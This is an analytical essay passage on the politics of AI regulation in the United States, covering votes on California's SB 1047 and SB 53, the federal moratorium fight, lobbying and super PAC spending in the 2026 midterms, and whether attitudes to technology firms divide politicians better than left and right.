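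The parties differed little on general questions about regulating AI, but more on what government should do. Overall, 65% of the legislators surveyed thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, while 53% of Republicans preferred less formal oversight and another 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

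This pattern could explain why a Republican might share Wiener's concern about catastrophic risk and still reject his bill. SB 1047 combined a warning about danger with compulsory audits, fines and new state powers. The survey suggests that these measures would divide the parties more than the warning would, although it included no questions about catastrophic harm from frontier models.

The survey's response rate was only about 2%, so its figures are uncertain. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the results may exaggerate the demand for early regulation. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, which affects the overall totals but not the separate figures for each party. Nobody replied from California or Texas, two of the states that matter most to AI companies.

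The sample was also small, with about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true gap on formal regulation could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points, so there probably is a gap. The apparent agreement on risk is less certain, because a sample this small would often miss a true difference of 10 or 15 points.

### Two Colorado bills

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four AI measures that became law between 2019 and 2022. The two from Colorado offer the most useful comparison because the same legislature considered them only a year apart.

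In 2021 Colorado legislators voted along party lines to pass a bill on insurers' use of AI and customer data. The bill required insurers to test their systems and report the results, and its supporters wanted to stop pricing systems from discriminating against protected groups. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes.

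In 2022 the legislature passed a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools and set interim rules for its use. Some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill, even though the measure was strict and policing often divides the parties. Six academics supported the restrictions, and only two witnesses opposed them, one from a security industry association and one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

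Party and ideology alone cannot explain why the same Republicans voted differently a year later. The insurance bill put new duties on established private companies, while the facial recognition bill mainly limited the government. Racial discrimination was also central to the debate over the insurance bill, but it was only one of several concerns about facial recognition, alongside privacy and accuracy. Because the bills differed in several ways at once, comparing the votes cannot show which difference mattered most.

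Bipartisan support for the facial recognition bill complicates the findings of Parinandi and colleagues, who used the bill as an example of consumer protection and found that consumer-protection bills were more partisan on average.

The other two states give some clues about what divides legislators. In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent, with support from both parties. Two years later, a small group of Republicans opposed an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity. An Idaho bill on software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial at first required proof that the software was free of bias. The bill passed unanimously after legislators dropped that requirement and kept a rule that the public could inspect how the software worked.

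Jacobson and colleagues conclude that sponsors can sometimes avoid a party fight by choosing which existing policy area to attach AI to, a tactic they call "subsystem shopping". A bill presented as a transparency measure may win support from Republicans who would reject the same bill if it were presented as a measure against racial bias. The researchers expect this tactic to become harder as companies organise their lobbying and the parties settle on their positions.

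This account fits the two California votes of 28 August 2024 fairly well. The parties already disagreed about who should police speech, and the vote on AB 2655, which dealt with election content on large platforms, divided completely along party lines. SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes that neither party had made its own issue, and it split Democrats as well. Most Republicans still opposed SB 1047, as the survey's findings on binding regulation would suggest.

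### What a decisive study would need

The best evidence to add next is how each party voted on three laws passed after SB 1047: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three regulate frontier developers, so they are much closer to the present debate than the bills of 2019 to 2022. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *What They Are Saying*, called the vote on SB 53 bipartisan, which could mean that most Republicans supported it or that only one did. SB 1047 was also bipartisan in that weaker sense. Only a count by party, with missing votes listed separately, would show whether SB 53 divided the parties less than SB 1047 did.

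The votes on SB 53 could be especially informative because many of the same California legislators also voted on SB 1047. If the Democrats who opposed SB 1047 supported SB 53, they probably objected to the first bill's terms and not to regulating frontier models. If many Republicans also switched to supporting SB 53, that would support the finding that binding duties divide the parties more than disclosure does. Ideology would be a more likely explanation for the votes of members who opposed both bills.

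A decisive study would also need a measure of each legislator's ideology, based on votes on other subjects, to compare members of the same party. In the Assembly vote on SB 1047, only seven Democrats voted no and two Republicans voted yes. These are far too few for that comparison, so researchers would have to combine votes from several states.

The study would also need comparable bills on other subjects. A party difference of 65 points could mean that AI is less partisan than most business regulation in California, or about as partisan. Votes on privacy, product safety or environmental rules in the same chamber and year would show which. The study should also include bills that failed in committee, or it will miss some of the disagreements that kept AI bills from reaching the floor.

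Researchers would have to weigh votes by when members cast them. An aye that gives a bill its 41st vote is better evidence of support than one added after the bill has passed, and the 99 to 1 vote should count for very little. For bills like the moratorium, where leaders avoid a clear vote or settle the outcome beforehand, a confidential survey taken before the vote would be more useful than the roll call. The survey would have to reach far more than 2% of legislators and should include questions about specific duties, such as outside audits of frontier models, as well as about AI in general.

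## Whether money, home districts and public office explain positions better

The best reason to think interests produced the unusual alliances on AI is that interests do not divide neatly between left and right. A progressive and a moderate can both represent technology workers. A conservative from Tennessee and a liberal from Hollywood both have performers to protect. A Republican attorney general loses as much power as a Democratic one when Congress stops states from enforcing their laws. If interests explain the alliances, nobody in them needed an unusual belief about AI, and they looked strange only because one technology affected so many groups at once.

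Interest can also explain some changes of position. For example, Marsha Blackburn reversed her position on the five-year moratorium, and OpenAI accepted state laws as a model for Congress once California and New York had passed them.

But almost everyone has several interests, so it is easy to find one in hindsight that fits any vote. A fairer test is whether people with the same interest took the same side.

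### Voters and local industries

Three of the eight congressional Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 represented parts of Silicon Valley, which fits the idea that home districts explain positions. The other five represented districts elsewhere in California, including in San Diego and Orange County.

San Francisco is harder to explain by home district. Scott Wiener and Nancy Pelosi both represented the city, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there, yet he wrote SB 1047 and she opposed it. In November 2026 the city elected Wiener to Pelosi's seat in Congress over Connie Chan, the city supervisor Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). The race was not a referendum on AI, and Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, found at least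 $18 million of spending behind Wiener and $5 million behind Chan. Still, writing the bill did not stop Wiener from winning in the city that perhaps had the most to lose from it.

The Assembly vote also fits the explanation poorly. Of the seven Democrats who voted no, only Evan Low represented part of Silicon Valley, while others came from places such as Bakersfield, Anaheim and Sacramento. Ambition may also explain two of the votes, although two are too few to rule out coincidence. Low and Luz Rivas, another of the seven, were running that autumn for the congressional seats of Anna Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas, who were retiring and had signed the letter to Newsom.

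Tennessee is the best case for this explanation. Brown and O'Brien reported that Nashville's country music industry championed the ELVIS Act, the state's law against AI copies of artists' voices. On the Senate floor, Blackburn praised the states for "protecting our entertainers" and also mentioned broadcasters, podcasters and authors. Her interest in keeping the ELVIS Act predicts both her deal, which seemed to exempt the law, and her reversal when the exemption looked unreliable.

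Yet Tennessee's other Republican senator, Bill Hagerty, represents the same musicians and did not cosponsor Blackburn's amendment on the day she filed it. The music industry gave both senators a reason to protect the law, so it does not explain why Blackburn led the fight. She probably did so because of her long campaign for children's safety online.

### Officials defending their own powers

According to an old Washington saying, officials' positions depend on the offices they hold. Attorneys general enforce state laws, governors sign them and legislators write them, so a moratorium on enforcement would have taken some power from all three. Many officials of both parties opposed it. After the Senate vote, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors" before she mentioned the budget bill or the American people.

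The powers of office also help to explain Newsom's veto message. He rejected SB 1047 but would not concede that frontier AI was a federal matter, and a governor who wants to keep his options open has reason to do both. The Democrats Zoe Lofgren and Eshoo, both members of Congress, said in 2024 that the subject belonged to Congress, and their Republican colleagues Jay Obernolte and Ted Cruz said the same in 2025.

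There were exceptions. Ten of the 27 Republican governors did not sign the letter against the moratorium, including Greg Abbott of Texas, who had a new AI law to protect. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, supported a pause that would have suspended his state's law. Lofgren and Eshoo defended California's privacy laws against preemption while serving in Congress.

Self-interest is also hard to separate from principle because people who believe in state government are more likely to seek state office. Someone who changes jobs provides a better test. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 as a state senator, and he enters Congress in January 2027. If he comes to favour overriding state laws, his new office will be a likely reason. Belief will be the better explanation if he keeps defending them after he no longer helps write them.

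### Lobbying and donations against SB 1047

Once SB 1047 had passed, its opponents needed only to persuade Newsom to veto it. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended during the pandemic in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator began formal lobbying in California for the first time, also using a lobbyist with close ties to the governor. Garrison Lovely described both hires in The American Prospect and credited the news about Kinney to Fast Company.

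Newsom then vetoed SB 1047, as the two firms wanted, but this is weak evidence that their lobbyists persuaded him. His veto message did not mention start-ups or open-weight models, which were among the firms' main concerns, and a year later he signed SB 53. He also had his own reasons to protect an industry that employs people and pays taxes in his state.

Lovely also raised possible conflicts of interest among the Democrats in Congress. He added up donations from the 20 largest contributors to each of Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna over their careers. Leading AI companies and investors accounted for more than $2.7 million, and software companies in industry groups that opposed SB 1047 accounted for another $1.5 million. Google was the largest source, at nearly $1 million. Lovely noted that Lofgren's daughter works on Google's legal team and that Google had written letters against the bill.

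He did not claim that anyone had sold a vote or a signature. His article includes no reply from the three members about the money, though they had defended their positions on other grounds.

The $4.2 million total is less striking in context. The three had served about 69 years in Congress combined, so it averages roughly $60,000 per member per year. It was nearly half of what they had received from their top 20 contributors, not of all their donations. It also includes gifts from the companies' employees, and a Google engineer who donates to Lofgren and lives in her district is also her constituent. Eshoo was retiring when she signed the letter, so she had no further campaign to pay for.

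Lofgren's family connection is more personal, but it is hard to know how much it mattered. Lovely reported that Lofgren had been a leading opponent of other bills to regulate large technology companies. That record could come from conviction, her district or her ties to the industry.

Lovely also raised the issue of Pelosi's investments. Her financial disclosure for 2023 showed that her household owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In June and July 2024 her husband bought Nvidia shares worth an estimated $2.4 million, and in July he sold Microsoft shares worth an estimated $2.1 million. The article includes no comment from her on these holdings, and the disclosures don't show why she opposed the bill. Safety tests and audits would have cost companies of that size very little compared with their profits, so it seems unlikely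 that SB 1047 would have affected the shares much.

Critics were more convincing when they questioned Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator's claim to speak for "little tech". Both had invested in OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz also had a stake in Facebook, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. The two firms therefore had money in some of the companies the bill was most likely to cover, as well as in start-ups.

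### Money behind the supporters

The bill's opponents asked similar questions about its supporters. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to effective altruism (EA), according to Goldman. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a threat to human survival. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things". The list included groups funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

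Tan was implying that one circle of donors had paid for what looked like a broad campaign. The funding is documented, and so is the fact that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Hendrycks did not respond to Goldman, but he had told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever it contained. That comment questioned the opponents' motives but did not address the funding.

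Unlike an investor, Open Philanthropy would have earned nothing from compulsory safety tests, but grants still create interests. People who work for an AI safety group keep their jobs only while donors think AI is dangerous, and a few rich donors can make a small movement look like a large one. At least one donor, Tallinn, also had a commercial stake as an early investor in Anthropic. But this funding can't account for the whole coalition, because SAG-AFTRA and the Service Employees International Union have their own members and income.

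Anthropic had a more direct interest, because a company that already writes safety plans can meet a legal duty to write them more cheaply than a competitor that does not. Goldman described a wider fear that regulation would serve a few large developers. But Anthropic's conduct in 2024 does not look much like an attempt to put its rivals at a disadvantage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the bill came too early and that companies should first agree on "responsible scaling policies", their own rules tying safety measures to a model's abilities. The company then asked Wiener to weaken the enforcement provisions. These requests would have reduced its rivals' costs as well as its own.

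### The rival campaign groups

After losing the moratorium vote, the industry turned to elections, The Next Web (2026) reported. Its main tool was the super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

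The rival Public First network wants stronger safeguards. One of its leaders is Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts Anthropic's gifts to the network's nonprofit arm at $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections and that Amodei gave $1 million himself. The restriction has limited effect, because a group that receives money for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

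The industry spent more on candidates at first but did not keep its lead. These totals all come from a tracker run by Transformer. Fortune (2026) published the tracker's June figures, and Gage used its November figures.

| Date in 2026 | Groups favouring light rules | Groups favouring stronger rules |
|---|---|---|
| April | $8.2 million | $3.6 million |
| Late June | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
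| 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

By November the second column included groups funded partly by teachers' unions and Democratic donors, as well as Public First. The table leaves out lobbying, and Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Even so, the industry's side spent less on these races, which needs explaining if AI politics is simply a matter of industry money overwhelming everyone else.

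The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The industry therefore defeated its target without electing an opponent of regulation. It did better in Georgia's 14th District, Marjorie Taylor Greene's former seat, where Leading the Future's Republican arm backed the winner, Clay Fuller.

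Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's biggest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

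| Group | Results in the November 2026 races it entered |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost in South Carolina, Montana's 1st District and North Carolina's 1st; nearly all its wins were in safe seats |
| Public First | Its Democrats won, including Wiener; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance, backed by AI workers and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic strategists | All six candidates it opposed lost |

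Gage's guide, the source of these results, counts three competitive races for Leading the Future, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. Either way, the results are poor evidence of what the money achieved, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that most of the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Similarly, Public First's Democrats and Republicans had the same sponsor and roughly the same message on AI, but the Democrats won and most of the Republicans did not.

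Voters' own interests were clearer in local ballots, where they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Gage also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. His view fits the results better, since voters can call almost anything in the news a major factor and still vote for their usual party.

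### People and companies that interest explains badly

Musk supported SB 1047, perhaps to slow down OpenAI, which he had co-founded and now competed against. But the bill would have put the same duties on his own company, xAI. He had publicly insulted Wiener a month earlier, so his support was not a personal favour. His long-standing fear of AI explains his support more simply than a hidden business plan does.

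The positions of OpenAI and Anthropic are even harder to explain by interest. Both were based in San Francisco and sold access to frontier models whose weights they kept private, and SB 1047 would have given them the same duties. Yet OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic came close to endorsing it. By 2026, OpenAI's president and Anthropic were financing rival political networks. Meta's opposition to SB 1047 is easier to explain by interest, because the company published its models' weights.

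Financial interest does little to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI differed on the bill, because it could account for either position. Anthropic might profit from a reputation for safety, but OpenAI's leaders had also warned about extinction and could have sought the same reputation. If Anthropic had opposed the bill, the cost of complying could have explained that just as easily.

Some people also donated against their apparent financial interest. Gage lists Dream NYC, funded by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, as an ally of Public First, so its OpenAI donors were helping the side that OpenAI's president was spending money to defeat. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backed another allied group, although a technology billionaire might be expected to dislike new technology rules.

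The networks did not simply follow party lines either. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Donors who care mainly about AI policy have reason to want allies in both parties, whether their aim is to protect profits or prevent a catastrophe.

### Whether donations cause positions or follow them

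Industry money might not have changed any votes even if every legislator who took it voted with the industry, because donors look for candidates who already agree with them. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act before either network spent anything on his race, and Wiener had written SB 1047 before the networks existed. In Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, described its aim as "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions," which sounds more like choosing allies than changing opponents' votes.

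Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's largest super PAC network and a model for the AI groups, spreads small sums across races its candidates are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) argues that this spending rewards loyal politicians and improves the network's record. In 2026 Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Money spent on safe candidates who are already friendly to the industry mostly follows their positions rather than shaping them.

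Other spending does not follow candidates' positions on AI. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that backs Republicans, spent $810,000 supporting Susan Collins of Maine, who had cosponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. The group probably cared more about keeping a Republican Senate than about her record on one provision.

Money can still influence politicians who never receive any. A legislator who sees a network spend $8 million against Bores may decide to leave AI alone. White thinks much of the crypto groups' power came from this fear, and Hashim expects Congress to fear the AI industry less after its losses in November. A study that only compared legislators who received donations with those who did not would miss this effect, because both groups could be afraid.

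A better test would compare how members' votes and public statements changed after Leading the Future launched in August 2025. The launch created a new threat for members who faced voters in 2026, but a much weaker one for senators elected in 2024, whose terms run until 2031. If only the members up for election became friendlier to the industry, fear of its money would be a likely cause. If both groups changed equally, new arguments or events would be more likely. Retiring members allow a similar comparison because they no longer need the industry's donations. Eshoo sided with the industry when she was retiring, but a useful study would need many more cases.

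Researchers could also compare the AI votes of members from districts where an industry-backed candidate barely won with those of members from districts where one barely lost. A difference would suggest that the industry can change policy by changing who sits in Congress, even if it never changes a member's mind.

Lovely noticed that the congressional letter against SB 1047 repeated much of the language used by industry lobbyists. This suggests the arguments came from lobbyists, but members may have borrowed the wording because they already agreed with it. Private records, such as dated drafts and meeting records, could show whether a member was undecided before meeting a lobbyist and opposed the bill afterwards. Researchers would still have to work out whether the member had responded to the lobbyist's argument or to the money behind it.

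## Whether AI politics has a dividing line other than left and right

Self-interest does not explain the positions of several people, including Elon Musk, who supported rules on his own company. Some analysts think these people fit a different pattern, in which attitudes to technology companies and rapid change now divide each party and predict positions on AI better than left and right do.

### The case for a second line

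The political scientist Saunders (2026) makes the most detailed version of this argument in *AIPolitics 18*, starting with a chart of economic and social views. The horizontal axis runs from redistribution to free markets, and the vertical axis runs from socially liberal at the top to socially conservative at the bottom. In 1960 the line separating Democrats from Republicans was nearly vertical, because the parties disagreed mainly about economics. As race, culture and education came to matter more, the line turned by roughly 90 degrees. By 2024 it was nearly horizontal, with most educated social liberals in one party and most populists and social conservatives in the other. Saunders warns that the angles are only illustrations.

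He then draws AI as a second line at right angles to the first, which produces four groups:

| | Against AI | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Lina Khan | Gavin Newsom, Reid Hoffman, Alex Bores |
| Republicans | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Marsha Blackburn | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, JD Vance, Elon Musk |

The two groups against AI both attack the power of large technology companies, but Saunders thinks they agree more about who is to blame than about what to do. Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, sued to stop mergers, while Hawley has focused on online platforms' legal protection and on banning TikTok. Saunders also limits his claim to politicians, donors and policy experts, since voters ranked AI well below inflation and health care when he wrote in May 2026.

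On this chart, a line at right angles to the 2024 party line runs roughly where the party line ran in 1960. If Saunders is right, the division over AI is therefore the old economic division, which no longer separates the parties cleanly. Meyerson (2026) sees a similar change in *A Tectonic (or Techtonic) Shift in American Politics?*, where culture-war populism seems to be giving way to economic populism.

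Saunders puts both Bores and Andreessen on the side that favours AI, although Bores co-wrote New York's frontier safety law and Andreessen helped pay for the campaign to defeat him. Saunders also puts Musk on that side, although Musk supported SB 1047. Someone can be enthusiastic about AI without trusting the companies that build it, so a line between people for and against AI mixes up attitudes to the technology with attitudes to the companies.

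### How conservatives and Democrats describe their own splits

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes three camps. One camp, the sceptics, comes mostly from the religious and populist right and includes Hawley and the governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox. They worry about children, workers and local communities. Many draw on Christian social thought and remember the factory closures that came with globalisation. Bannon calls the future they fear "technofeudalism", in which rich technology investors control everyone else.

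The optimists, who include Sacks and Andreessen, strongly support preemption. They are the smallest camp but have the most money and the best access to the White House. Dean Ball, who had argued against SB 1047, later worked for the Trump administration and then joined OpenAI. He wrote that "the future of America feels genuinely exciting" and compared AI to a train that can lay its own tracks. Brad Littlejohn, a socially conservative policy adviser, compared it to a runaway train and told the magazine that "even the technology's builders can't tell us where this is going".

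Most elected Republicans are between the optimists and the sceptics. They generally favour business and usually side with the optimists, but will make small concessions to the sceptics. For example, they might ask companies to pay more for their data centres' electricity without limiting how many data centres they can build.

Sorting people into AI sceptics and optimists, as well as left and right, still doesn't account for some disagreements. Sceptics disagree with one another about whether the government should own shares in AI companies, and so do optimists. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, want to sell advanced chips to China, while the American Enterprise Institute, which is otherwise friendly to AI, does not.

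Democrats may be just as divided. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect more than two camps. Sanders and his allies want moratoriums and protection for workers, while business-friendly members want milder versions of the same policies. Others would start with disclosure rules that states already have, or follow safety advocates on audits and chip exports. A party insider told them that Democrats had no plan and were "just various tribes warring in the dark". Gage distinguishes left-wing populists from the other factions because they start by asking who has power rather than what AI will be able to do.

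### Whether these are ideologies too

Populism, federalism, religious traditionalism and libertarianism are all general beliefs about state, market and society, so they are ideologies by the usual definition. One could therefore object that the unusual alliances show only that a left-right scale is too simple a measure of ideology, not that ideology fails to predict positions on AI. Rand Paul opposed the moratorium because he dislikes federal orders to the states on any subject. His ideology predicted his position very well, although a score that placed him on the far right would not have.

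Saunders puts libertarian thinkers such as Adam Thierer outside his chart because they do not fit either party's groups.

The objection is right about people like Paul, but with enough ideologies to choose from, an analyst can find one to match any vote. Libertarianism, for example, could have led someone to either side of the moratorium. Thierer wanted Congress to protect the market from state rules, while Paul, who is also close to libertarianism, wanted to protect the states from Congress. An ideology explains a position only if it would have predicted that position beforehand, preferably from what the person did on other issues. Paul passes this test, but a belief in states' rights does not explain Blackburn's position, because she was willing to let Congress override state laws once it had passed the protections she wanted.

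### A test with nine actors

The table below rates nine participants in the two fights. "Trust in federal power" means willingness to give the federal government the main say over AI. A dash means the participant did not play a leading part in that fight. The source for Newsom's position on the moratorium is Ted Cruz, who named him among its opponents.

| Actor | Left–right | Trust in technology firms | Trust in federal power | SB 1047 | Moratorium |
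|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener | Left | Low | Low | For | – |
| Elon Musk | Right | Low | Unclear | For | – |
| Zoe Lofgren | Left | High | High | Against | – |
| Gavin Newsom | Left | Medium | Low | Against | Against |
| R Street Institute | Right | High | High | Against | For |
| Ted Cruz | Right | Medium | High | – | For |
| Bernie Sanders | Left | Low | High | – | Against |
| Josh Hawley | Right | Low | Unclear | – | Against |
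| Rand Paul | Right | Unclear | Low | – | Against |

Suppose that being on the left, distrusting technology firms and distrusting federal power should each make someone support SB 1047 and oppose the moratorium. If "medium" counts as trust and unclear ratings are left out, the columns give these results:

| Column | Correct on SB 1047 | Correct on the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right | 2 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
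| Trust in technology firms | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Trust in federal power | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 |

Trust in technology firms predicts positions best, missing only Newsom's. But the ratings were made after the votes, and it would be easy to choose them to fit. Musk owns technology companies, so another analyst might rate his trust as high. Cruz spent years accusing social media companies of censoring conservatives, so his trust could be rated as low. With those two changes, trust correctly predicts only 7 of the 10 positions.

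Even Wiener's stance toward the tech industry is disputed. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reports that many of the industry donors behind Leading the Future despised him for his safety bills. But Saikat Chakrabarti, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff, who was running against him for Congress, suggested that Wiener would end up in Big Tech's pocket.

The federal column has a different problem. Sanders wants a federal government strong enough to control AI companies, while Cruz wants one that stops the states from regulating AI and does little itself. If the column measured only willingness to override the states, Sanders would move to "low" and the column would correctly predict every position on the moratorium. But it would then measure almost the same thing as support for the moratorium.

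The choice of actors also biases the comparison against the left–right column. People write about Musk, Hawley and Lofgren because their positions were surprising. Party predicts the positions of ordinary legislators much better, as it did in the Assembly vote on SB 1047. In a fair test, raters who didn't know the members' views on AI would rate every member before the next vote, using their record on subjects such as antitrust and social media.

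### How a new issue acquires party loyalties

Perhaps the parties have not had time to divide over AI. Jacobson and colleagues, who studied early state AI laws, argue that coalitions around a new issue are barely formed, unlike the stable coalitions with shared beliefs that surround established issues. Legislators do not yet know which position belongs to their party, so they can work with people they would normally oppose. This period can end because of how sponsors define the problem, what remedy they propose, which interest groups take part, or which existing policy area the bill is attached to.

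Idaho's bill on software that assesses defendants shows that the way an issue is defined matters. Its supporters first said that the software could be racially biased. That drew legislators into an old argument about whether such bias existed, and one opponent called the bill a solution in search of a problem. The Republican sponsor then began to stress that nobody could see inside the software's "black box", and neither party had a fixed position on secret software. The bill passed unanimously after legislators dropped its test for bias.

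The remedy matters because the parties already disagree about how much government should do. Both can usually accept a duty to notify people or publish information. But Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of this agreement is only apparent, because Democrats may see a weak rule as a first step while Republicans may hope it will prevent a stronger one. The disagreement appears when someone proposes the stronger rule.

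Interest groups can speed up the process or slow it down. In the researchers' survey, Republican legislators gave much more weight to private companies' views than Democrats did, which would normally turn them against regulation. In Idaho, however, the bail insurance industry helped write the bill because the software threatened its business. An industry that fears AI can therefore lead Republicans to support regulation, as Nashville's musicians helped do in Tennessee.

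Politicians in both parties have tried to make AI a party issue. Cruz linked state AI laws to a subject on which Republicans already agreed when he blamed the moratorium's defeat on people who wanted "woke AI". *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) presents AI rules as a Democratic cause in its title, although the article also calls for turning a "bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk" into law. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in 2026, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

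Leicht predicted much of this in *AI & Jobs*, soon after the White House published its AI plan in July 2025. He argued that a party in power while AI spreads cannot easily campaign against it, and that Republicans would also lose donors if they tried. Democrats could attack the alliance between Republicans and technology companies. They also had more reason to, because AI seemed most likely to threaten the office jobs of young people in cities, who mostly vote Democratic. Republicans could answer that building data centres creates manual jobs in their states. Leicht's forecast has held up well for Democrats but less well for Republicans, since Hawley has made opposition to AI a growing part of his political identity.

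Leaders may have less control over this than Leicht's account suggests. Saunders contrasts two theories of how the parties came to divide over race and culture after the 1960s. In the first, party leaders took positions and voters followed. In the second, which he has defended since the 1990s, leaders only made the choice clear, and voters then moved to the party that matched their existing beliefs. If the first theory is right, a strong enough leader could settle each party's view of AI. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* suggests watching for a politician who does for AI what Trump did for trade. If the second theory is right, a leader who misjudges voters' beliefs will lose some voters.

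One experiment suggests why parties were slow to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Others read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from an invented politician. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6.

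But the optimistic and balanced statements also made people about three points less likely to say they would sign a petition, and the pessimistic one did not make them more likely. The statements reduced polarisation, because each had most effect on people who had started with the opposite view. These results offer little evidence that a party could use AI to excite its supporters. However, the politician was fictional, so the experiment cannot show how Republicans would react to the same words from Trump.

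### What 33 parliaments show

The best evidence against a second dividing line comes mostly from outside the United States. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, September 2026) examined 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual search for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 speeches, and a language model then picked out the 5,317 that dealt with work.

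The model recorded whether each speech described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted to do about it. It had no information about the speaker's party. On the main sample of 538 speeches, it agreed with a human coder 97.8% of the time about whether a speech dealt with AI and work. The researchers then compared seven families of parties, adjusting for the country and the year.

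| Party family | View of AI and work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about nine in ten speeches | Regulate or restrict |
| Greens | Mostly threat | Evenly split |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Support adoption |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives | Opportunity in more than 80% | Support adoption |
| Radical right | Opportunity in more than 80% | Support adoption |

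These shares leave out speeches with no clear view. Chueri and Törnberg conclude that party families fall along a single dimension, from those that want to enable AI to those that want to regulate it, and their order is close to the usual left-right order. Radical-right parties talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind, much as other right-wing parties do. This is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for these nationalist parties, which could have led the parties to defend those workers against AI.

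Parties in government were also somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment. This difference remained after accounting for party family, but it was smaller than the gap between left and right. Ministers must deliver growth, which gives them a reason to sound hopeful about AI, but the difference does not prove that taking office changes a party's view.

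The study is weaker evidence about the American disputes over AI legislation than its size suggests. It covers speeches about work, not votes on catastrophic risk or the powers of states. In countries with two chambers, it covers only the lower one, so it leaves out Senators Hawley, Blackburn, Paul and Cruz. It also compares whole parties. If 40 Republicans praised AI and 10 attacked it, the party would still look favourable, but a second dividing line is meant to explain those 10.

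### Why the American populist right differs

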